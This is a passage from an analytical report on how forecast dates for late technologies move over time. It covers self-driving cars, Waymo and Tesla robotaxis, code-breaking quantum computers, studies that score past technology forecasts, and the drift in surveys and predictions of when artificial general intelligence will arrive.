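| July 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a person | End of 2021 |
| April 2022 | Driving ability equal to a person's or better | End of 2022 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 |

Between February 2019 and May 2023, a period of about four and a quarter years, Musk's forecast date became four years later, a slippage rate of 0.94. The wording varied, but each forecast was for a car that could drive itself almost anywhere without help. No Tesla could do that by any of the forecast dates. In April 2019 Musk was also "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis in 2020, and expected more than a million of them.

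In 2017 Musk said the hard part was making a car work more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because nobody would want to fall asleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. A system can look nearly finished in a demonstration and still be years from safe use, because the remaining failures come from rare situations.

Rare failures also take a long time to measure. If cars drive N miles without a death, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that their true death rate is below

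3 / N deaths per mile.

American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. A company using deaths alone to show that its driverless cars were at least as safe would therefore need about 240 million miles without a death. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but even these require far more driving than a demonstration involves.

Self-interest may have contributed too. Musk's forecasts helped to sell cars and shares, and investors sued Tesla over them. In September 2024 a judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism, and dismissed the case. That argument is a reason not to rely on them as forecasts. Musk did warn listeners in July 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

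### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. On a strict reading of Brin's forecast, this should have taken five years. It took about eight, or 1.6 times as long, which is close to the average overrun for a large dam.

Waymo's driverless taxi service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo initially admitted riders gradually in some of these cities, but in October it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that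 rate, a crash on one ride in a thousand would mean about 51 crashes a day.

Waymo's robotaxi service still covers very little of the United States. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) uses Bloomberg's estimates to list service areas totalling roughly 3,900 square kilometres, almost half of it in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The total is about 0.05 per cent of the country's land area, but a much larger share of its population lives there.

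Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. In January 2026 Musk expected the service to reach dozens of major cities by the end of the year. By November Tesla was running cars without monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida. These cars had driven 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October, about 1.4 per cent of the 240 million in the example above.

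Driverless cars have arrived, though people were right to doubt Musk's repeated predictions that they were a year away. Waymo succeeded first by solving an easier version of the problem. A taxi company can limit its service to streets it has tested, whereas the owner of a private car expects it to work everywhere. The company also earns fares and gains experience in each district it adds.

Fusion cannot start as easily. A reactor that produces half the electricity it needs is useless as a power source, even for one town, and its builders cannot test thousands of copies every day. Driverless cars are therefore evidence that a late technology can arrive, but weaker evidence that fusion will follow the same course.

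Driverless taxis now carry customers, but they have not yet proved profitable. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its own driverless taxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. Money helped Waymo, whose rich parent, Alphabet, was willing to wait, but Cruise's failure shows that money alone was not enough.

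### The odds of a code-breaking quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while each bit in an ordinary computer is always one or the other. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor very large numbers quickly, which would break much of the encryption that protects banking and the internet.

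Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the security company evolutionQ, estimated in 2015 that the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer was one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Since 2019, evolutionQ and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, have surveyed experts almost every year on how likely such a computer is within periods from 5 to 30 years. Each expert picks a range of probabilities, such as "5 to 30 per cent", so each average has a lower and an upper value.

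| Edition | Within 5 years (upper reading) | Within 10 years (lower reading) | Within 10 years (upper reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | | 31% |
| 2024 | 14% | 19% | 34% |
| 2025 | | 28% | 49% |

The figures for the first two editions come from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), and those for the third from *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*.

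Calculating a slippage rate requires a predicted date, but the experts gave probabilities. One way to get a date is to choose a probability and see when each edition's forecast reaches it. In the 2023 edition, the probability reached 31 per cent after 10 years, in 2033. In the 2024 edition, it rose from 14 per cent at 5 years to 34 per cent at 10. At a steady 4 percentage points a year, it reached 31 per cent after 9.25 years, early in 2033. The date had slipped by a quarter of a year in one year, a slippage rate of 0.25. The 14 per cent mark gives the same rate.

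The next edition reversed the direction. In 2024 the chance reached 34 per cent in 2034. If the experts in the 2025 edition thought success equally likely in every year, a 49 per cent chance within 10 years means 34 per cent after 6.2 years, in 2031. If the odds instead rise in a straight line from zero, they reach 34 per cent after 6.9 years, late in 2031. The date moved two to three years earlier in a single year, a slippage rate between about −2 and −3. (The two editions came out 15 months apart, and counting from publication makes the rate −1.5 to −2.)

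The makeup of the panel could exaggerate this change. It had only 26 experts, compared with 47 in an earlier edition, according to that edition's *Executive Summary*. If more optimistic people answered this time, the average would rise even if nobody changed their mind. EvolutionQ also sells protection against quantum attacks, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses, so early dates are good for its business. That might make every edition too alarming, but it would not explain a sudden jump between two of them.

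Other forecasters expect a longer wait. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an analysis of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, gives about a one-in-six chance by 2035, 30 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. If the chance rises steadily between 2040 and 2050, it passes one in two in about 2047, roughly 20 years away. Mosca's forecast of an even chance by 2031 now looks early too, since the upper reading of the latest survey puts that point at about 2035. That would be a slippage rate of 0.4 over ten years, although it compares one person's forecast with a panel's.

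### Fewer qubits and better ones

Recent results gave the experts reason to change their minds. Qubits are prone to errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable logical qubit. For a long time the extra qubits added more errors than they corrected. In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a 105-qubit chip on which each step up to a larger group of qubits roughly halved the error rate. KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026) calls this "exponential error suppression". At that rate, ten more steps would cut the errors about a thousandfold.

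KPMG also lists Microsoft's Majorana 1, a chip from February 2025 that uses a different kind of qubit, but many physicists doubt that Microsoft has shown that those qubits work. Other laboratories have produced stronger evidence. According to a summary of the survey by quantum.security, error correction had passed break-even on several types of hardware by early 2026, meaning that a logical qubit outperformed the physical qubits it was made from.

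Estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break encryption have also fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney at Google and Martin Ekerå in Sweden estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million. Google researchers have since lowered the estimated requirements for breaking another common type, based on elliptic curves.

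The requirements for quantum computing are shrinking, whereas the energy required for laser fusion grew as experiments went on, a sign that the physics was harder than expected. But a million qubits is still almost 10,000 times as many as the Willow chip had, and engineers have not yet shown that they can connect and control so many at once.

Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, write that there is no known fundamental barrier to building large-scale quantum computers and that managers should think in terms of "when" more than "if". Fusion scientists could have written the same about fusion power at any time in the past fifty years, so the lack of a known barrier is no guide to how long the engineering will take.

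The error rate is still the main cause of the wait for useful quantum computers. A lack of money is not an obvious cause. In 2018 the US Congress authorized more than $1.2 billion for quantum research over five years, and the European Union began a ten-year programme worth €1 billion. Companies have since added their own money.

### Cases chosen for being late

| Technology and milestone | Forecast | Delay so far | Main cause | Late 2026 |
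|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeders as a major power source | 540 by 2000 | 26 years | Cheap uranium and high building costs | Three large fast reactors running, India's starting up |
| Driverless rides for the public | By 2017 | 3 years, in one area | Rare but dangerous situations | 14 American cities |
| A private car that drives itself anywhere | By the end of 2017 | 9 years | The same | Not achieved |
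| Quantum computer that breaks common encryption | Even chance by 2031 | Not yet due, estimates about 4 years later | Errors in qubits | Not achieved |

This table does not show how likely late technologies are to succeed, because its examples were chosen for being known to be late and for having different outcomes. Choosing only notorious failures would be just as misleading. Suppose experts predict that each of 100 technologies will arrive in 20 years, and 50 do. Of the 50 that are late, 35 arrive over the following 20 years and 15 never do. A critic who then looks for technologies that are still "always 20 years away" will find only those 15, because people stopped joking about the other 35 once they were in use. The critic may conclude that late technologies always fail, even though 70 per cent of them arrived. To estimate the odds for fusion, a researcher would have to list every technology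 that was late at a given time, including the forgotten ones, before finding out what happened to each.

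## Studies that score many technology forecasts

A few researchers have checked every dated forecast they could in books, reports or surveys from decades ago, and their results can be compared with fusion's record. The success rates they found range from 14 to 76 per cent, largely because they define success differently.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent did. The experts gave high grades to business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and very low grades to human hibernation and mining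 with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, checked this against 25 "less likely" innovations that Kahn and Wiener had added. They would bet on these at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, which correspond to chances of 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have thought the main hundred were more than 83 per cent likely. People who answer hard general-knowledge questions are also overconfident, but they are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim to be 90 per cent sure.

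Few old forecasts can be checked this way, because few included probabilities. A forecaster with perfect judgement who had given each of the hundred innovations a 45 per cent chance would have got the same score.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical experts did little better than other people, and expertise in the field being forecast made no difference.

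### Why the scores range so widely

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule. They counted a forecast as right only if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003, while one made in 1990 for 2020 could be off by nine years in either direction. The study covered 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

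Mullins, who co-wrote that study, later applied the same rule to forecasts with horizons of at least ten years in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The paper drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990. They covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Analysts could establish the outcome of 435 and used 423 in the statistics. About 36 per cent were right.

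Military forecasts seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 statements about 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology would exist by 2020. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and tested it, put it on sale or used it experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

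Since 1971, Japan's government has surveyed experts roughly every five years about the next 30 years of technology. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true.

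| Study | Sample | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average grade of 2 or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 long-range forecasts | Date within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | A tested system exists, with partial credit | 76% |
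| Yokoo | 4,320 topics in five surveys | Fully or partly realized, at any date | About 70% |

The 14 per cent comes from Kott and Perconti's review of earlier work. They also scored their own sample with a looser test, which counted a forecast as right if the technology had advanced significantly and was still attracting research money. By that test, 89 per cent of the forecasts were right, and every fusion forecast since 1955 would be too.

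The measured accuracy of Delphi forecasts depends heavily on how they are scored. Mullins checked 61 expert-opinion forecasts, 60 of them from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, which had pioneered the Delphi method, and found that only 16 per cent were right. Assessors in Japan counted 70 per cent of Japanese Delphi forecasts as right, but they ignored the forecast dates because they often could not tell exactly when something had come true.

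### Field, method and horizon

Forecasts about information technology do best in almost every study. In Albright's sample, about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and no other field passed 50 per cent. Kott and Perconti's experts gave forecasts about sensors, communications and other information systems an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about vehicles, weapons and armour. In Japan, information technology had a high share of fully realized topics, while energy and transport did poorly.

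Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Mullins found some support for this. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for expert opinion in the trimmed sample. But the comparison is largely between a few documents. The trend forecasts came from NASA and two United Nations bodies, and many were about city populations, which change slowly.

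Energy forecasts did only slightly worse in that study than technology forecasts in general, with 31 per cent right against 37 per cent. With just 32 energy forecasts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 49 per cent. That range includes the 21 per cent expected from random guessing, so the sample is too small to show that energy forecasters had any skill at predicting dates.

The studies differ on whether longer forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond 10 years. Mullins found almost no change, with 34 per cent of forecasts right at 10 years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 and 37 per cent beyond 20. The scoring rule allows a larger error for a longer forecast, so a constant success rate still means errors grow with the length of the forecast.

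### Japan's postponed topics

The Japanese surveys are the closest parallel to fusion's long series of forecasts because they often repeat a topic from one survey to the next. Yokoo lists several topics whose forecast dates kept changing.

| Topic | Early forecast | Later forecast | Slippage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control across a large city | 1983 (made in 1971) | 2003 (made in 1992) | 0.95 |
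| Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | 1993 (made in 1977) | 2007 or 2011 (made in 1992) | 0.9–1.2 |
| Large thin-film solar cells above 20% efficiency | 1998 (made in 1987) | 2004 (made in 1992) | 1.2 |

These rates are similar to those for fusion, so fusion is not the only technology whose forecast date recedes by about a year per year. In 2009, cancer drugs that stop metastasis had still not arrived, and the experts expected them to be in general use by 2032. However, Yokoo chose the topics as illustrations and does not say how many others had dates that receded like this.

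When a topic failed, assessors most often blamed technical difficulty. In energy and transport they also blamed cost, which was sometimes the main obstacle. About 30 per cent of the failures from the fourth and fifth surveys had lost out to another technology, as hydrogen cars did to battery cars.

The 70 per cent success rate considerably overstates how often the forecasts came true. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) compared the surveys about 20 years after each one. The share of fully realized topics fell from 28 per cent for the first survey to 10 per cent for the fifth, and another 58 per cent of the fifth survey's topics were only partly realized. Part of the decline may be due to the questions, since later surveys asked more often about scientific understanding and widespread use, which are harder to judge.

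The institute's newer follow-up, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found about 70 per cent at least partly realized. The government institute that runs the surveys also commissioned this assessment, so it has an interest in a good score. The institute added a twelfth survey in 2025 (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*), but most of those forecasts will not come due for years.

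### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for a technology as to underestimate it, and Mullins reached the same conclusion for longer horizons. If optimism explained the errors, nearly all the wrong dates would have been too early.

The averages behind this result leave out the worst delays. A forecast's date error can be measured only if the event has happened, and Mullins had dates for 236 of the 423 events. The study also dropped 12 forecasts whose events came more than 23 years late. A 1976 forecast of a fusion plant by 1998 would not affect the average, because no such plant has been built.

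Including the events without dates can greatly change the balance between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. Of the 236 events with dates, 152 fell inside the allowed window and 84 outside it. Suppose half of the 84 came early and half late. Counting the 187 events without dates as late then gives 229 forecasts that were too optimistic and 42 that were too pessimistic, a ratio of more than five to one. This exaggerates the bias, because many of the 187 concerned populations or economic growth, where a wrong number doesn't mean that something arrived late. But the even balance Mullins reports still cannot rule out widespread optimism about technology.

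Some forecasts did prove too pessimistic. In a survey completed just before February 1997, Japanese experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. That month, a Scottish team announced that it had cloned Dolly the sheep this way. In the fifth survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to be realized after 2010, but assessors judged 29 of them at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, where experts had also set many distant dates, only one or two topics were realized early.

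### Solar panels and batteries

Energy forecasters have nevertheless greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that researchers use to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none exceeded 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

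The average projection implied that solar costs would fall by 23 per cent over ten years, but they fell by 80 per cent. At the projected rate, costs would not have reached their 2020 level until about 2072.

Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson reviewed more than 80 estimates of battery costs in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles* (2015) and found that the leading carmakers were already paying much less than earlier publications had reported.

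In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues checked past forecasts by experts and by simple trend models against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The trend models came closer overall, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every case.

Both groups studied the costs of products already on sale, which limits the comparison with fusion. Solar cells worked in the 1950s, and forecasters could draw a cost trend from the decades of sales that followed. No one has yet sold fusion electricity, so forecasters have no sales data from which to draw a cost curve.

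### Small units and large plants

One proposed reason for the fast progress of solar panels and batteries is that they are small and identical. Engineers often describe falling costs with Wright's law, in which each doubling of the total number produced cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage, which has been about 20 per cent for solar panels. A gigawatt of solar power takes around 2.5 million panels, so a factory's total production doubles about 21 times between its first panel and its first gigawatt. A company that builds gigawatt fusion plants would reach its first gigawatt with a single plant, before any doublings.

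Small units also let engineers test new versions often, which Turchi saw as an advantage of electric rocket engines. Flyvbjerg and Gardner found a similar contrast in construction projects, where costs overran by an average of 1 per cent for solar power and 120 per cent for nuclear power.

This seems to favour fusion companies with compact designs, but small plants are also likely to cost more per kilowatt. Engineers often use the rule of thumb that a plant's cost grows with its capacity to the power of 0.6, which would make a 50-megawatt plant 3.3 times as expensive per kilowatt as a 1,000-megawatt plant. It would take 10 large plants or 200 small ones to reach a total of 10 gigawatts.

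| Cost cut per doubling | Large plant, cost per kilowatt | Small plant, cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for both | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| None for large, 20% for small | 1 | 0.60 |

To become cheaper than the large design, the small design needs both more units and a larger cost reduction from each doubling of the number built. Meng and colleagues' projections for 2030 suggest that the larger reduction is plausible, because the trend models gave lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones.

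Fusion plants are hard to shrink because larger plasmas generally hold their heat better, and a small machine needs as thick a blanket as a large one to catch the neutrons. The fuel capsules used in laser fusion are suited to mass production, but the laser and the reactor chamber would still be large.

Small technologies still need early buyers, as fuel-cell cars showed. Solar cells had an early market in satellites, but a small fusion plant would have to compete with other sources of electricity from the start.

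### What the samples leave out

None of these studies used a random sample. The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents, partly for their analytical rigour, so careless forecasts are probably under-represented. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to check. They also turned hedged statements, such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made", into flat predictions, so cautious forecasters would have got no credit for their doubts.

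Vague wording also lets a generous judge give a high score. According to Hinesight, the futurist Ray Kurzweil rated 78 per cent of his own predictions as correct and 3 per cent as wrong. Luu, a much stricter grader, rated 7 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions as correct, though the two may not have scored the same ones.

The studies also do not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their work and of the field. Including such surprises would make past forecasters look more pessimistic.

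### A starting estimate for "20 years away"

If an expert says in 2026 that a technology is 20 years away, the predicted date is 2046, and the 30 per cent rule allows any year from 2040 to 2052. A reader with no other information can start from Mullins's 423 forecasts, again assuming that half of the badly timed events came early.

| Outcome | Share of past forecasts | Arrival in this case |
|---|---|---|
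| Early | 10% | Before 2040 |
| About on time | 36% | 2040–2052 |
| Late | 10% | After 2052 |
| No recorded arrival | 44% | Unknown |

The chance of arrival by 2052 is therefore about 46 per cent. If the on-time arrivals are spread evenly over their window, the chance of arrival by 2046 is 10 + 18 = 28 per cent.

The estimated chance that a forecast is right should then be higher if the forecast extends a measured trend, and lower if it rests on expert opinion about a large plant that nobody has built. The record of delayed construction projects may also help in setting the lower estimate. The studies are too inconsistent to determine the exact size of either adjustment.

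The estimate should then change with events. If the technology passes an important test on schedule, and the reader thinks this was twice as likely for a technology that will arrive by 2052 as for one that will not, the odds double from 46:54 to 92:54 and the chance rises to 63 per cent. If it misses the test, and the reader thinks a miss was half as likely for a technology that will arrive by 2052 as for one that will not, the odds halve to 23:54 and the chance falls to 30 per cent.

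## How predicted dates for artificial general intelligence have moved

Dated forecasts of human-level machines are slightly older than dated forecasts of fusion power. In 1950, five years before Bhabha's speech in Geneva, the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by about 2000 a computer could pass for a person in a short written conversation 30 per cent of the time. Within two decades, other researchers were predicting much more capable machines at earlier dates.

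### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In November 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

No such machine existed in 1978 or in 1985. If the two milestones are roughly the same, and Minsky's range is reduced to its midpoint, the predicted date moved from 1985 to about 1976 in five years, a slippage rate of about −2. AGI therefore seemed to be approaching quickly just before a long period of disappointment.

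Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people whose dated claims about AI and automation, made between 1950 and 2025, had failed by August 2026. All but one were too optimistic. A list of missed deadlines will contain mostly optimistic predictions, because someone who expects a machine in 2050 and gets it in 2026 has made a large error without missing a deadline.

### A database of 95 predictions

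Armstrong and Sotala tried to study AI predictions more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave even odds of such AI arriving.

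The predictions were often more than 50 years apart, but many were for a similar number of years ahead. Of 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. If forecasters in every decade predict AI in about 20 years, the slippage rate is 1, as in the joke about fusion. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range, and Armstrong and Sotala call the expert cluster weak evidence.

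A test of 55 predictions did not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's estimated lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that expert predictions are indistinguishable from non-expert ones. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this conclusion to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public dataset does not divide forecasters into experts and non-experts, so it can't show whether expertise helps. If only the expert and non-expert labels were wrong, 34 of the 95 predictions still fall in the cluster.

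The paper also compared recent predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found similar time horizons. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the failed group could include only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012, which excludes every 50-year forecast made after 1962.

Apart from the spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala had a general reason to distrust these dates. People become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI had ever seen it arrive. They also distinguished "grind", steady work whose duration managers can estimate, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), studied five well-known predictions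 and found that experts were generally overconfident.

### Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can include researchers who would never publish a date, whom databases of published predictions miss. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarizes early surveys, and the research group AI Impacts has run a series with nearly the same questions each time.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Even chance by | Horizon (years) |
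|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Superhuman AGI | 2045 | 36 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 of about 550 people invited | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two AI conferences | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | About 700, from two conferences | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778, from six venues | The same | 2047 | 24 |

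*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the 2012–2013 survey, whose respondents also gave a 90% chance of reaching its milestone by 2075. The last three surveys used a stricter milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

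Half of the people who answered this question in 2023 gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reaches 50 per cent in 2047, which may differ from the middle respondent's date.

Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved one year earlier, a slippage rate of about −0.2. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that AI Impacts counts between the next two surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rate was

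−13 / 1.17 ≈ −11.

By comparison, the straight lines through fusion forecasts have rates of 0.75 and 0.57.

A rate of −11 cannot be a trend. With that rate and a 24-year horizon, the formula for the true wait gives two years, which would have put high-level machine intelligence in late 2025, and it did not arrive then. The rate since 2016, about −1.9, gives a date of about 2032, but that also depends mostly on the single jump.

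The new venues in 2023 may account for part of the 13-year shift, because forecasts depend heavily on who answers. In the 2016 survey, Asian researchers gave dates more than 30 years earlier than North Americans did.

### Tasks and occupations

Other participants in the 2023 survey estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave it an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than the survey's date for machines being able to do every task. In 2022 the date for full automation was 2164, so the slippage rate was about −41.

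An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the second date should not be later than the first. The question was about occupations that machines could automate, whether or not employers did so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report largely drafted by language models for the research organization RAND, nevertheless explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment.

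The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents imagine AI that does everything better than people and then goes unused for generations. Probably few did. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. The word "occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon or a lorry driver, while "task" suggests something a computer could do now.

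The predicted date also depends on how an analyst combines the answers, so the same survey can support a headline about 2047 or one about the end of the century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both questions and uses the middle respondent instead of the average curve. That respondent gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A quarter of the researchers put the chance by 2048 at 1 per cent or less.

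A newer project shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In one survey question, panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the report first presented as the chance of rapid progress. A comment under the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, records the correction. The two quantities can differ widely, since an expert who is certain that progress will be slow would still answer 25 per cent if they expected a quarter of the panel to wrongly call it rapid.

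### A date that slipped just before the event

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, and the forecasts for one of them were badly wrong. In 2023 researchers thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054.

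The predicted date had moved four years later in fourteen months, a slippage rate of 3.4 years per year. On that evidence, it was slipping faster than the date for fusion ever did. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, after a wait of under two years instead of about 29.

LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

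### Metaculus and Shane Legg

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus can revise their estimates whenever they like. Its questions about AGI specify the tests a system must pass, and the stricter version includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait had fallen from 50 years to five by 2025. If the longer figure dates from 2020, the predicted date moved from 2070 to 2030, a rate of −8 years per year.

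Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has hardly changed his predicted date. He used to publish a forecast of human-level AGI at the end of each year. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016) reproduces the last of these, from 2011, in which Legg gave "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025".

The mode is the most likely year. The mean is later because a log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates, and the date with even odds lies between the two:

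median wait = (mean wait)^(2/3) × (most likely wait)^(1/3).

Counting from 2011, Legg's earlier forecast works out to 17^(2/3) × 14^(1/3) ≈ 16 years, or 2027. In a 2023 interview he gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028. His date had moved about one year later over twelve years, or 0.08 years per year.

Bhabha also kept to his date and was wrong. Legg's forecast has held up much better so far, since most AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 expected AGI after 2050 and many have since moved their estimates closer to his. But his forecast is hard to refute because it leaves a one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives after 2036, so even several more years without it would not show that his odds were unreasonable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, says only that powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible". It focuses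 on AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become superhuman in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, a distinction many readers missed. Some of them belong to the AI Futures Project, which has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

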